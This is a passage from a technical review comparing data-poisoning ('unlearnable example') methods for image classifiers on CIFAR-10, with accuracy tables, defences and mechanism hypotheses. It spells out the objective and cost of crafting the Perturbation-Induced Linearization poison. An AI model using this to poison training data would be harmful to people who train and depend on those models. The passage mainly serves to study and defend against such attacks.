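and trains a ResNet-18 on the result. This removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions, and it lowers accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 90.16%.

The next table compares Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise with the two original families. The grayscale row comes from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* and the others from *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, and the last four rows give a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy.

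| Test | Synthetic | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's fit to the noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary training | 25.75 | 24.56 | 7.96 |
| Last layer retrained on clean images | 43.31 | 39.56 | 69.99 |
| Grayscale conversion | 82.79 | 89.15 | 19.38 |
| Orthogonal projection | 87.99 | 65.17 | 14.74 |

The linear test gives the same result for all three, but in the other rows the synthetic noise resembles error-minimizing noise. It is therefore a good stand-in for error-minimizing noise but a poor one for the error-maximizing poison, so Yu and colleagues' experiment explains the error-minimizing family much better.

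The projection result on its own is weaker evidence. The linear model trains on whole images, so it may miss a linear signal that it would find in the noise alone. Robust error-minimizing noise is also perfectly separable by itself, but projection left the victim's accuracy at 25.83%. With class-wise error-minimizing noise, which is much easier to find, projection raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98%.

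Zhu, Yu and Gao's defence, which makes the poisoned images hard for a two-layer network to fit, also works better on error-minimizing noise. It restored accuracy to 88.01% on that noise and 61.19% on the error-maximizing poison. Adversarial training restored accuracy to about 84% on both.

### Crafting with linear classifiers only

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (PIL) takes the linear account furthest by using no deep network at all to make the noise. The poisoner trains a linear classifier g on clean images, freezes it, and then looks for the perturbation that

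minimizes over δ: λ · CE(g(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(g(x − δ), uniform), within the budget ε.

CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL measures how far the classifier's prediction is from giving every class the same probability, and λ is 0.9. The released image is x − δ. The first term makes δ by itself look like the correct class to the linear classifier, and the second makes the released image uninformative to it.

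With 30 PGD steps, the whole procedure takes about 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimizing noise and 40,140 seconds for the class-targeted error-maximizing poison in the same paper's timings. A ResNet-18 trained on PIL images reached 12.77% clean test accuracy, and four other architectures reached between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, the ResNet-18's accuracy was near 2%.

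PIL came from a search for easily learned linear noise, but it is in effect an error-maximizing poison. Its δ resembles the correct class and the poisoner subtracts it, so the released image moves away from that class according to a frozen clean model. In the worked example, this would produce the reversed means of the second row. PIL also resists grayscale conversion, which leaves accuracy at 17.01%, close to the 19.38% for the class-targeted poison.

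*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that all these poisons work by making the victim network behave more like a linear model, which limits what it can learn. It measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack. In the main comparison, half the training images were poisoned. With an FGSM step of 1/255, the drop was 13.37 points larger with error-minimizing noise than after training on clean images alone, and 25.44 points larger with the class-targeted error-maximizing poison. The other six methods also increased the drop.

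This is weak support for the hypothesis. A network that relies on patterns no larger than 8/255 will be sensitive to small changes, whether or not it has become more linear. At that coverage, the victim networks also still classified clean images with about 89% accuracy under either original poison, so the extra sensitivity cannot by itself explain the low accuracy of a fully poisoned network.

Another experiment in the paper tests whether a network follows the noise by moving perturbations onto randomly chosen clean test images and counting how often the network predicts the noise's label. It did so for 96.36% of images with PIL, but for only 17.97% with robust error-minimizing noise, although a linear model can separate that noise perfectly. Separable noise can evidently poison a network even if the network doesn't predict labels from the noise alone.

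### One mechanism, two, or a shared shortcut with different content

The case for one mechanism is that both families add a weak but consistent signal that a network can learn instead of the usual features. Simple networks detect both, and adversarial training undoes both on CIFAR-10. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also reports that clean images of the same class produce more similar gradients in networks trained on either poison than in a cleanly trained network. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, average similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 after clean training, 0.27 to 0.41 with error-minimizing noise, and 0.29 to 0.53 with the error-maximizing poison. But any network that misclassifies most clean images may show this increase, since many of its gradients would push toward the same correct label.

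Zhu and colleagues offered another shared explanation in 2026. They found that mutual information falls together with accuracy in all effective unlearnable examples. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. They used this finding to design their own poison, but it does not explain how a given kind of noise reduces mutual information, and two different kinds could both reduce it.

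The case for two mechanisms rests on what the network learns. Relabelling and retraining the last layer show that error-maximizing noise contains useful class features under wrong labels, while networks trained on error-minimizing noise keep few useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also say the two methods reach the same goal in different ways. However, the mechanisms do not divide strictly by whether the noise maximizes or minimizes a loss. Hypocritical perturbations minimize a loss but seem to contain real class features, as error-maximizing noise does.

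A shared shortcut with different content fits the evidence best. In every case, the noise predicts the label during training and the network comes to rely on it. The damage then depends on what the same pattern means in clean images:

- If clean images contain it but it indicates another class, the network makes systematic mistakes, and accuracy can fall below chance. This is the error-maximizing case.
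- If clean images mostly lack it, the network has little to go on, and accuracy falls toward chance. This matches most results for error-minimizing noise.
- If clean images contain it and it indicates the correct class, the network keeps much of its accuracy, as with sample-wise hypocritical perturbations.

This account does not require the noise to be linearly separable, so it also covers autoregressive noise. Its weakest part is the claim that error-minimizing noise lacks real class features, because the evidence for it is indirect. A linear classifier could test this with little compute if it were trained on hypocritical perturbations, which point toward the correct class, and then applied to the other two kinds of noise. It should do worse than chance on untargeted error-maximizing noise. On error-minimizing noise, it should score near 10% if that noise has no real class features, and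 well above 10% if it does.
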